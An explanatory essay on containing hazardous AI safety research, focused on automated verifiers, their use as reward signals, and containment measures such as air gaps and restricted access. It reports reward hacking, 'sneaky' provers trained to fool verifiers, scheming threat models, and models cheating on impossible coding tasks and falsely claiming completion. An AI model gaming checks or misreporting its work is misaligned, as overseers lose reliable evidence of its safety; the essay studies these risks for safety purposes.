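# Containing Hazardous AI Safety Research: Automated Verifiers and Other Dual-Use Work

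## What hazardous safety research is and what containing it means

Hazardous safety research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer, but its methods, tools or findings could cause serious harm. For example, a censor could also use a method for controlling a model's behaviour, and a program that checks a model's work could also be used to train a more capable model. Research containment means limiting where such work runs, what it aims at, and who can access its tools and results.

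Suppose a team wants to catch bad research by AI systems before anyone relies on it. The systems produce more experiments than people can read, so the team builds another model to read them and mark the faulty ones. If this checker is good at telling sound research from bad, the team can use the same safeguard to train a stronger AI researcher. A second model makes thousands of attempts, the checker scores each one, and the team trains the second model to produce more of what scored well.

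Other researchers have built that training loop on purpose. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a judge by rewarding a language model for picking the more cited paper in each of 720,341 pairs matched by field and period. They then had a judge with about 4 billion parameters grade a model with about 30 billion as it learned to propose follow-up research ideas. Three outside language models compared the trained model's ideas with those of its untrained version, and by majority vote they preferred the new ones 81.5% of the time. Nobody tried the ideas out, so the figure measures only how promising they look to other models. When an ordinary language model with no training as a judge did the grading instead, the win rate was 73.0%. Some of the hazard therefore comes from models that anyone can already download, and the purpose-built judge added to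 it. Tong and colleagues wanted to speed up science, not make AI safe, and they put their code online.

### Safety research and its side effects

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines technical AI safety as research and development, in computer science, engineering, mathematics or similar fields, that aims to advance the safety of AI systems. Because this definition depends on the aim, research can meet it without making AI systems safer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides the field by how each part addresses hazards, which it defines as sources of danger with the potential to harm. Robustness research helps systems withstand hazards, monitoring research helps people identify them, and alignment research makes the AI systems themselves less hazardous. Systemic safety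 covers wider problems such as malicious use. The checker in the example began as a monitoring tool, but once it grades a model during training, it also shapes how that model behaves.

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, apply the term to alignment itself. The training that makes a chatbot refuse to explain bomb-making will also make it refuse to discuss a massacre if the training examples are changed. They cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann still do not want alignment research to stop, because they think it is necessary to prevent serious harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives a similar warning and suggests that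 technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method makes dangerous misuse easier.

A capability externality is a gain in a system's general abilities that comes as a by-product of safety work, even when no one means harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two new models that both beat an old one on some measure of safety. One is otherwise no more capable than the old model. The other is also more capable in general, and its effect on overall safety is unclear, since a more intelligent system can avoid mistakes more easily but can also do more damage. One of their examples is training language models on users' preferences. Researchers often present this as teaching a model human values, but users prefer smarter models, so the training makes models smarter. Another example is truthfulness, which consists of accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches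 how often it is right) and honesty. Work on accuracy advances general ability, so they recommend that safety researchers concentrate on calibration and honesty.

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to report both how far a method improves its safety goal and whether it can raise general capabilities, and to try to improve the ratio between the two. They say more cautious researchers should avoid raising general capabilities altogether. They show that this is possible with anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Detection scores tend to rise with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, but some methods improve detection by means other than making the model more accurate. Some researchers object that they can't study long-term safety problems without more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems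 don't require such models, and that safety researchers can leave the rest of the field to build them. They are also skeptical of teams that want to race ahead because they trust their own motives, since a lasting lead is hard to count on and the same resources might reduce more risk if they went into safety research.

This scheme doesn't fit verifiers well. A team that tests its verifier on standard benchmarks may find no gain in general ability, because the gain appears in whatever model someone later trains with the verifier. Tong and colleagues checked that training had preserved their judge's general abilities, but the model trained with that judge was the one that learned to propose better ideas.

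How safety research is classified also depends on the choice of baseline. OpenAI's alignment paper *prover verifier games improve legibility* trained a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker verifier could check, in the hope that people could check them too. The method gave half the performance gain of training for correct answers alone, and human evaluators could still assess the solutions accurately. The Decoder reported that evaluators made nearly twice as many errors when the model was trained for correct answers alone. The result is a capability externality if the baseline is an untrained model, but a sacrifice of capability for safety if the baseline is the usual way of training.

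### Automated verifiers

An automated verifier is a program or model that judges, without a human, whether an output is correct or has a stated property. The simplest are ordinary software. A unit test runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof in a formal language follows by the rules of logic. Other programs compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, which works well for plain numbers and less well for answers with many equivalent forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests one such rule-based program and 13 language models as verifiers on 168 items. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference verdict on 95.24% of them. The paper also reports that a strong model-based verifier made the most difference in training where the answers were harder to check.

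Some outputs have no answer key, so the verifier has to use something like judgement. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) scores mathematical proofs, and the one in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) grades scientific prose against a set of written principles. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a language model marks research plans using a rubric, or scoring guide, for each plan. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a model has to redo a published experiment and reproduce a figure from the paper, and a coding agent running GPT-5.5 judges the attempt. The agent considers how closely the new figure matches the old one, whether the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the model used its computing budget, and whether it followed its instructions without cheating.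 The model never sees the rubric during training, which makes the rubric harder to game.

A general verifier judges quality or correctness across many kinds of task, while a property-specific verifier checks only one stated safety property. The method in *Containment Verification* (2026) is close to property-specific. It proves that the ordinary software between an AI agent and the outside world enforces the stated safety rules whatever action the AI returns. The guarantee holds however capable the AI is, provided that everything it does to the outside world passes through that software. The proof does not depend on the quality of the AI's work. The replication judge is very different because it assesses the quality of the research as well as cheating, which is a safety matter.

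Verifiers can affect capability through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. The model makes several attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle then repeats. In the version that Tong and colleagues used, the program subtracts the average score of a group of attempts from each score and divides by the spread, so it favours attempts that beat the group's average. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, and a separate model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the scores come from answer keys, unit tests or formal checkers. A training program can also use an automated verifier's judgements as scores, without having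 to pay or wait for a person.

Diplomats use the word "verification" differently, to mean checking whether states or companies keep an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union ran a Joint Verification Experiment that helped progress on arms control. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research into AI verification mechanisms may be particularly well suited to cooperation between rival states. Their conclusion does not apply to automated verifiers, which check a model's output rather than a government's conduct.

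### What there is to contain

A team with a hazardous project may have to contain the model it is studying, the tools and methods it builds, and the findings it writes down, each of which gets out in a different way.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls an agent dual-use "by construction" if it can search the literature, design laboratory protocols, write and run code and order reagents. A safety test of a model in a chat window is not valid evidence about the same model once it has a browser and a code interpreter. A model with such tools can take actions that cross its limits in the middle of an experiment without anyone on the team intending it, so containing it means restricting what it can reach while it runs.

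A verifier, by contrast, does nothing until someone runs it. The worry is that someone copies it: an intruder, a departing employee, or the public once the team has released it. Nobody can call the copies back. An outsider may not even need a copy, since anyone who can submit work to the verifier and read off the scores has something to train on. The team therefore has to guard the verifier's answers as well as its code. (A model under study is also a file, and a thief can copy it in the same way.)

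A finding can get out without a breach if another team discovers it independently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in a 2009 draft of *Information Hazards*. The published version (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of these are data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Others are idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous because a capable developer can work out the details. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to repeat it. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, where public discussion of the worst possibilities shortens an adversary's search for the most effective way to do harm, even if all of those possibilities are already in print. Secrecy can also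 be dangerous, since an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

No team can now contain the idea of using a model's verdicts on proofs or research to train models, because it has already been published. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* and *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* appeared between November 2025 and August 2026, and in all of them the verdicts became the reward signal for another model or for a later version of the same model. A team can still withhold a particular verifier, the data behind it or the details that make it work well, and it can publish some of these without the rest. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives an example of partial release, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge whose makers first filtered out sensitive content so that others could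 measure the hazard without receiving that content.

### Three measures and three views

Research containment combines three measures. A controlled environment is computing infrastructure that limits what the models and tools under study can reach. Its strictest form is an air gap, which isolates a computer or network from outside networks, including the internet. A narrow target limits what the team sets out to build, for instance to a property-specific verifier instead of a general one. Limited access restricts who can use the tools and read the results, often through tiered access, which gives vetted people more of a model, tool or result than the public gets. A team can defend its containment in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system or activity is safe enough in a stated setting.

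Hendrycks and Mazeika write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building far from the nearest town, and reduce vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. A narrow target reduces the hazard, as milder chemicals do, while a controlled environment and limited access reduce exposure, as distance from the town does. None of these three measures reduces vulnerability, just as milder chemicals and distance would not help the town withstand a leak that reached it.

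People who agree that some safety research is hazardous still disagree about how to handle it. Supporters of containment want the work to go ahead within limits of this kind. Supporters of openness want researchers to do it in public, where others can check the results and build defences on them. Supporters of prohibition want the most hazardous work banned, or at least paused until better safeguards exist.

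## How an automated verifier can become dangerous

A team should decide how strictly to contain a verifier based on how much the verifier can add to a model's abilities. Simple arithmetic shows where that gain comes from and how good a verifier must be to produce it.

### From verdicts to capability

Developers can use a verifier to improve a model that solves, say, only 5% of the problems it attempts. They let the model try each problem many times, discard the attempts the verifier rejects, and train the model on the rest. This makes similar attempts more likely, and they then repeat the process with the improved model. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, but with scores instead of a yes or no. Nobody has to write a correct solution, because the model already produces one occasionally and the verifier identifies it.

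If each attempt has a probability p of being correct, and the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts include at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, the chance of at least one correct answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 45 attempts it is about 90%. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 can therefore supply correct answers to most of the problems, as long as a verifier can identify them. The method can't help with a problem that the model never solves.

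The calculation so far assumes a perfect verifier. A real one rejects some right answers and accepts some wrong ones. If it accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Out of 1,000 attempts by the same model, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones keeps 45 right answers and about 47 wrong ones, so about 49% of the answers it accepts are right. If it accepts 0.1% of wrong answers, about one gets through, and about 98% of the accepted answers are right. The table gives this percentage for other solve rates, with the verifier still accepting 90% of right answers.

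| Share of attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, if 5% of wrong ones pass | Accepted answers that are right, if 0.1% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 82% |
| 5% | 49% | 98% |
| 20% | 82% | over 99% |
| 50% | 95% | over 99% |

False acceptances do the most damage on hard problems, where wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Even so, at a solve rate of 5%, the answers the poor verifier accepts are right almost ten times as often as the raw attempts. If training on them raises the solve rate to 20%, a smaller share of the next batch of accepted answers will be wrong, even with the same verifier. This is awkward for safety researchers because the verifier they want, one that rarely passes bad work, is also what a developer needs to produce training data.

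The formula treats the verifier's error rates as fixed, but training can change them. The wrong answers that get through are the ones the verifier can't recognise, and training on them produces more of the same kind. The model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted, which engineers call reward hacking. The AI blogger Beren argued in August 2026 that the reward is at fault, because a simple verifier gives the same score to an answer the model worked out and to one it stole from another company's servers. The model can generate attempts and collect scores without limit, while the verifier's information about what people want comes from a limited supply of human judgements. Beren expects training the verifier against the model to help for a while and then fail as the model gets better at searching for loopholes. A developer who doesn't keep improving the verifier may end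 up with a model that is mainly good at passing it.

### What the experiments found

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that the ease of training AI for a task is proportional to how easily the results can be checked, because anyone who can check solutions can also build an environment for reinforcement learning. Another version of the essay uses the phrase "verifier's rule", which fits better than "law" because Wei appeals to the history of deep learning, where researchers have managed to optimise almost anything they could measure. That history makes the rule plausible, but it doesn't establish that the relationship is proportional.

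One early way to get better verdicts was process supervision, in which the checker judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This catches a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues cite work by Lightman and colleagues that used human judgements of each step to train models to solve mathematics problems, and they note that these judgements were expensive. Researchers have since tried to use models to judge the steps instead. *ProofVerifier* (2026), a framework for checking proofs written in ordinary language, cites two 2025 papers on "process reward models", which score each step.

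OpenAI's prover-verifier games came from a safety project run by its Superalignment Games team. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In each round the team trained a new verifier on solutions that included those of earlier provers, so that it could learn from the tricks that had fooled previous verifiers.

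The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested them by training separate provers to attack them. One attack rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier, which amounts to running the training loop with no other check on the answers. The team counted this attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute (the computing power used in its initial training), attacks continued to succeed until the fourth round. When it had a hundredth, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. So the formula's fixed error rates are a poor guide for a weak verifier, but training a verifier against attacks can make those rates hold for longer.

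A verifier the same size as the prover did not become more robust over the training rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, though they could not rule out poor training settings. The experiment also trained the sneaky prover to write subtly wrong solutions. In a pilot study that the team described as flawed, human checkers with a time limit became worse at judging those solutions as the rounds went on. The team suggested using the sneaky prover to train better critics, but it could also help someone get bad work past reviewers.

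The games give only indirect evidence that a verifier can raise capability, since the team already had the right answers and used them in the reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dealt with proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough. Its team collected 17,503 competition problems, generated candidate proofs with a model and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small gaps got 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned to predict these scores, and it earned less reward the further its score was from the expert's.

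This first version of the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults in it. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. After the team added the meta-verifier's assessment to the verifier's reward, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the scores as accurately as before.

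The team then used the verifier's scores as the reward signal for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own proofs, and the assessment made up 24% of the main reward, so the model was rewarded for admitting errors. As the proofs improved, the verifier could no longer catch every fault in one reading. The team therefore ran many separate checks on each proof, used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported faults, and turned the results into new labels for training the verifier. In the last two rounds, this process replaced all human labelling, and the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

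The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. The model used a very large search, starting with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 checks of each proof, followed by up to 16 rounds of revision. The verifier's share of the gain is unknown because the results include no comparison with the same model trained without it. Still, the team built the whole training method around the verifier because it had no answer key. The work is much better evidence of the hazard than the prover-verifier games, although DeepSeek aimed to improve mathematics, not safety.

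### Reports of a universal verifier

Mathematics suits automated verifiers because experts mostly agree on what counts as a proof. A verifier that worked equally well on essays, business plans and scientific ideas would be more hazardous, and press reports in 2025 claimed that OpenAI was using something similar. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which drew on reporting by the technology news outlet The Information, described a "universal verifier" that automatically rates a model's responses, even in creative writing. The article linked the verifier to OpenAI's growing use of reinforcement learning before GPT-5 and said OpenAI had used the verifier in the experimental model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad.

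In its account of GPT-5's training, OpenAI confirms that the GPT-5 reasoning models learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, credited the olympiad result to "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling" in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. These statements fit the press account, but they don't mention a universal verifier, and general-purpose reinforcement learning can use many different sources of reward. The Decoder's article also gives no estimate of how much the verifier improved GPT-5.

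None of these accounts documents a link to safety research. Outsiders have speculated about such a link for an earlier OpenAI model. Weights & Biases' *Is OpenAI's o1 architecture hidden in plain sight?* discusses prover-verifier games in connection with the design of o1. OpenAI's safety team had published research on those games a year before the reports of a universal verifier. But the company had strong commercial reasons to build better graders, and the order of events can't show that the safety work led to the verifier. The universal verifier is therefore weak evidence that safety research speeds up capabilities, even if every detail in the press is right.

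### Finding faults in software

A verifier can also be dangerous without being used to train anything. Suppose a team builds one to check software for security faults before an AI agent runs it. A verifier that only confirms that a program obeys a stated rule gives an attacker little help. But when a program fails the check, the developer needs to know where and how it failed to repair it, and an attacker can use the same information to break in.

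The training loop makes this worse. A program can often check whether an attack on a test system succeeded, so by Jason Wei's rule the ability to exploit faults should be relatively easy to train. AI companies already restrict this ability in their general models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public but planned to allow concerning cybersecurity requests only from vetted users. Anthropic had not released Mythos, a model that seemed slightly better at carrying out cyberattacks. Neither model was built specifically to find faults, so these cases don't show how much a narrower checking tool would help an attacker.

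A report of one fault loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has installed the fix, but whoever owns the tool that produced the report can run it on the next program.

### When people trust a flawed verifier

A verifier might also do harm by persuading its own users that a dangerous system is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make their successors safe. In their version of the plan, each generation of agents helps to estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess the following generation.

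Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming or sabotaging it. The estimate can still be badly wrong, because some of the work has no clear standard of success and people make systematic errors when judging it. Developers can't safely give a powerful AI a real chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then decide how well the results apply to the real case. If the people making that decision all tend to miss the same kind of mistake, training agents on their approval will produce research that contains it.

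An automated verifier doesn't remove this problem if it learned from the same people. Suppose it accepts 5% of flawed safety studies. Those studies all have faults it can't detect. Training the researcher agents on its verdicts makes such faults more common, and a second pass by the same verifier won't reveal them. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no human would think to look for. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name from which the model under study can infer that it is being tested for scheming.

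Several studies can each be sound and still support a wrong conclusion together. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss the tendency. Then the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%, however carefully a verifier checked each one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research is especially prone to such shared errors, because copies of the same agent have the same training, and agents trained with the same reward model inherit its biases. The agents could also produce so much work that the connections between studies are hard to spot.

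In most sciences, later experiments correct errors of this kind. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues say that alignment can't rely on such corrections, because developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Their case is mostly theoretical, though they cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models can produce misleading work without a hidden plan, but not that people will miss it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

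In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about checking automated research. He divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a single number, such as a model's error rate. "Normal science" relies on experiments or on formal methods such as mathematical proof, and people have a fairly good record of judging it. "Conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, can't be tested in these ways, so people mostly have to think about whether it is right. Much alignment research is normal science. Carlsmith would automate that part first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest.

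His plan depends on how cleanly the experimental part separates from the conceptual part. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent running a simple safety experiment still has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous result. A verifier can confirm that the code ran and the statistics are correct, but this doesn't show that the experiment measured the right thing. This seems a serious problem for any safety case that bases a single claim about a new model on many verified experiments. It is less serious when people use a verifier to find errors that they can then confirm.

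Carlsmith also notes that training on a method for detecting problems is very different from using it only to check the result. A team could therefore keep one verifier out of training and use it as an independent test. If the team also uses that verifier as a reward signal, it may get a more capable model but lose some of the evidence that the model is safe.

### How much safety researchers add

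Many people who accept all of this still doubt that safety researchers should hold back, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build verifiers and already do. DeepSeek published one for mathematics, and other groups are working on verifiers for science and engineering. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checking reasoning in mathematics and engineering, cites a 2025 system called CompassVerifier. The title of the CompassVerifier paper advertises the system for both evaluation and "outcome reward", meaning reward based on the final result.

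Carlsmith argues that companies spend so much on capabilities that safety-motivated work in general probably adds little to them, and that a meaningful safety benefit would easily outweigh this contribution. He also thinks scalable oversight, using AI to help people evaluate AI, is clearly central to capabilities research. Any company that wants to automate biology or product design has to solve many of the same evaluation problems. If safety researchers stopped working on verifiers, they would give up tools they need while companies continued the work.

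Developers probably do need automated verifiers, because people can't read everything that a large group of AI agents produces, and their unaided judgement is unreliable for some tasks anyway. Despite their doubts, Bowkis and colleagues name scalable oversight as one of the two leading ways to train agents on research that people judge badly. The other is to train agents on easier tasks and hope they also do well on harder ones, but developers can't trust this without some way to evaluate the agents' work on the harder tasks. A ban on verifier research would make both approaches more difficult.

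The argument about commercial incentives has a weakness, though. If companies will soon build a given verifier anyway, safety researchers could wait and use the companies' version, so building their own adds less safety as well as less danger. Their work matters most when it produces something companies would not have built, or would have built only much later. A verifier that checks whether an agent is honest might be one example, since a company could sell a product without one. A breakthrough in judging open-ended research might be another, and it could also serve as a powerful reward signal. A large commercial effort therefore makes the average safety project less hazardous, but not necessarily an unusually successful one.

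The balance therefore varies by subject. In mathematics and programming, where companies already have good verifiers, one more from a safety team probably adds little. A verifier that can judge whether a research idea is good calls for more caution, because such judgements are hard to get and useful in almost every field. But safety researchers aren't the only people building verifiers of this kind, as Tong and colleagues' judge of scientific ideas shows.

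Experiments could replace some of this guesswork. A team could train copies of one model with different verifiers, using the same problems and the same amount of computing power. One copy would learn from the new safety verifier, another from the best public verifier, and a third from an ordinary language model acting as a judge. Independent graders would compare the copies on tasks that none of the verifiers had seen. The difference between the first two copies would estimate how much the safety team's verifier adds beyond the public one. The team could also measure how much extra computing power the public verifier needs to reach the same result, which would show how easily a company could make up the difference by buying more.

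Tong and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they compared their purpose-built judge with an ordinary language model. Training with the ordinary model as judge raised the win rate above 50% by nearly three-quarters as much as training with the purpose-built one. If safety verifiers showed a similar pattern, withholding them would deny a rival only about a quarter of the gain. However, language models picked the winners and may share the judges' preferences, so human experts or real experiments would give a better test.

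A one-off comparison would miss changes over many rounds of training. Two verifiers may start with the same error rates, yet one may keep working after the model has learned to exploit the other. Kirchner and colleagues' measure, the number of training steps before an attack succeeds, would capture some of this difference. The same study should also record how many serious errors human reviewers catch with and without the safety verifier, since a large gain in oversight might justify accepting a small gain in capability.

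It is harder to establish whether a safety paper led to a commercial method being developed sooner. Researchers can compare publication dates, but a company may have had the same idea earlier and kept it secret. Better evidence would come from the company's records of which verifiers it tried, where the ideas came from and how much each verifier improved the model.

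## The case for doing the research under containment

Teams often have to decide how to handle a verifier before anyone has measured how much it would add to a model's abilities. Supporters of containment think a team can go ahead without that measurement if it works within strict limits. In its strongest form, their argument has three premises:

1. Developers need automated verifiers to make AI safe.
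2. A verifier is hazardous mainly when it can judge many kinds of task and many people can run it. Building one is much less hazardous in itself.
3. A team can limit the verifier's range and its spread at a cost smaller than the safety benefit.

If all of this is true, a ban would deprive developers of tools they need, and open release would create a danger that the team could have avoided.

The claim that developers need verifiers holds only if companies keep building AI agents. Someone who wants a general halt can reject that claim, since after a halt there would be no agents whose work needed checking. Supporters of containment can reply that one safety team won't bring about a halt by stopping its own research.

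The claim about range and spread fits how verifiers raise capability. A rival can't train a model with a verifier it has no access to, and a verifier that checks one safety property gives little guidance on anything else. But the claim leaves out the danger that the team can train a more capable model with its own verifier, and the danger that an AI agent under study can do damage during an experiment before anyone has copied anything.

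Most doubts about containment concern whether the limits work and what drawbacks they have. Controlled environments have failed before, a narrow verifier may turn out to be useful for more than its makers intended, and secrecy keeps out people who might have found mistakes.

### Why supporters want all three measures

A narrow target limits what the verifier can be used for. A controlled environment and limited access both limit its spread, but they address different leaks. An air gap hinders intruders from the internet, but it doesn't stop an employee from taking the method to a new job. Strict limits on who may use the verifier don't stop an agent from reaching an outside network.

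Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the verifier gets out through the computers and a 10% chance that it gets out through the staff. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

Perfect computer security would only bring this down to 10%. A narrow target reduces the harm from a leak by either route, though it doesn't change the chance of one. It also restrains the team, because even staff with every permission can't do much with a verifier that checks only one property. Still, a team may need a powerful general model to build a narrow verifier, and that model also has to be contained.

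Whether all this is worth the trouble depends on how much harm the verifier could do. Suppose it would bring 10 units of safety benefit if the team released it, but only 7 under containment, because fewer people could use it and check it. Open release makes its spread certain, while containment lets it out 14.5% of the time. If H is the harm from its spread, measured in the same units, the expected values are

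open release: 10 − H

containment: 7 − 0.145H

no research: 0

With these invented numbers, containment is best when H is between about 3.5 and 48. Open release is better below that range, and dropping the project is better above it. If the chance of a leak were 50%, containment would be best only when H was between 6 and 14. People who agree on the logic can therefore support openness, containment or prohibition because they make different guesses about harm and leaks. The calculation assumes that no company is about to release a similar verifier.

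Containment is also attractive when the harm is uncertain, because a team can still publish a private result later, and publication can't be undone.

### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process its payroll. The agent handles staff records and may send data only to approved recipients, such as the bank and the tax office. A safety team wants to verify that the agent never sends data to anyone else.

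The team would first write the property down exactly. If A is the set of approved addresses, then for every message m that leaves the agent's computer,

destination(m) ∈ A

The symbol ∈ means "is in". The rule has to hold whatever the agent outputs. The specification would define a message as any data that crosses the computer's boundary, and it would allow only a named person to change the list. The team would not specify whether the bank ought to receive a particular record, because a verifier that could answer that would have to understand the records and the reasons for sending them, which would bring it closer to being a general verifier.

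All the agent's traffic would pass through a gateway, a small program that blocks anything sent to an unapproved address. As in *Containment Verification*, the team would prove that the gateway enforces this rule. An AI model would search for the proof, and an ordinary proof checker would confirm it. When a proof attempt fails, the software may return a counterexample, a case in which data would reach an unapproved address. The team would have to keep any counterexamples from attackers until it had repaired the gateway.

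The work would run on computers with no outside connection. The staff records would be invented, and dummy machines on the same isolated network would stand in for the bank and the tax office, so a mistake by the agent would expose nobody's data. The team would sort its outputs by how much damage each could do outside. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, need the most protection because anyone who copies them can run the model.

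| What the team makes or uses | Who holds it | What the team publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and proof checker | Everyone on the project | Everything |
| Gateway code and finished proof | Everyone on the project | Everything, after an outside review |
| Code and weights of the model that searches for proofs | Two custodians who don't work on the research; researchers can run the model but not copy it | Test results and a general description |
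| Counterexamples | The engineers who repair the gateway | A description of each fault, once users have the repair |

Before starting, the team would agree on what would stop the project. It would stop at once if any data left the isolated network or if someone copied the weights without permission. It would also stop if the researchers wanted to widen the property the verifier checks, and would restart only after a fresh review. The team would also train a small model on the verifier's verdicts inside the environment and test it on unrelated tasks. A gain above a preset limit would mean the verifier was less narrow than the team had thought. Someone whose career doesn't depend on the project would decide whether to stop it.

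Containment has little downside here, because anyone can run the published proof through the published checker without seeing the model that found it. But the example is favourable, because "never send data outside this list" translates easily into a formula. A rule like "never deceive the user" is hard to write as one, and a team that had to train a model to recognise deception would need to withhold much more.

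The scheme combines practices from elsewhere. Its rules on access and release draw on three organisations that restricted their own safety research or planned to. Only one of them, the British funding agency ARIA, was planning work on verifiers.

### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its research private. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained that results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The research aimed at what he called "deconfusion", or learning to think about subjects such as optimisation without talking nonsense.

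Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance whether such work would also make AI more capable, and he compared it to two mathematical tools. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so users know how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer to rely on but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares wanted to spread MIRI's results as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing them might speed up dangerous AI if they were like probability theory. MIRI couldn't tell which kind of results it had, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

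He also thought secrecy would help the research itself. MIRI's staff had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to think through. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. This argument is unusual, since people normally think secrecy hinders science, and it rests on the researchers' own reports about their thinking.

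Soares expected substantial drawbacks too. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism from outsiders. The longer it held a result back, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. He nevertheless expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

MIRI relied almost entirely on limiting access. It couldn't choose a narrow target, because it was looking for basic ideas that would apply to many kinds of AI. Soares's account of the policy mentions no penalty for leaks and no outside reviewer, so enforcement seems to have depended on the staff agreeing with the policy's purpose.

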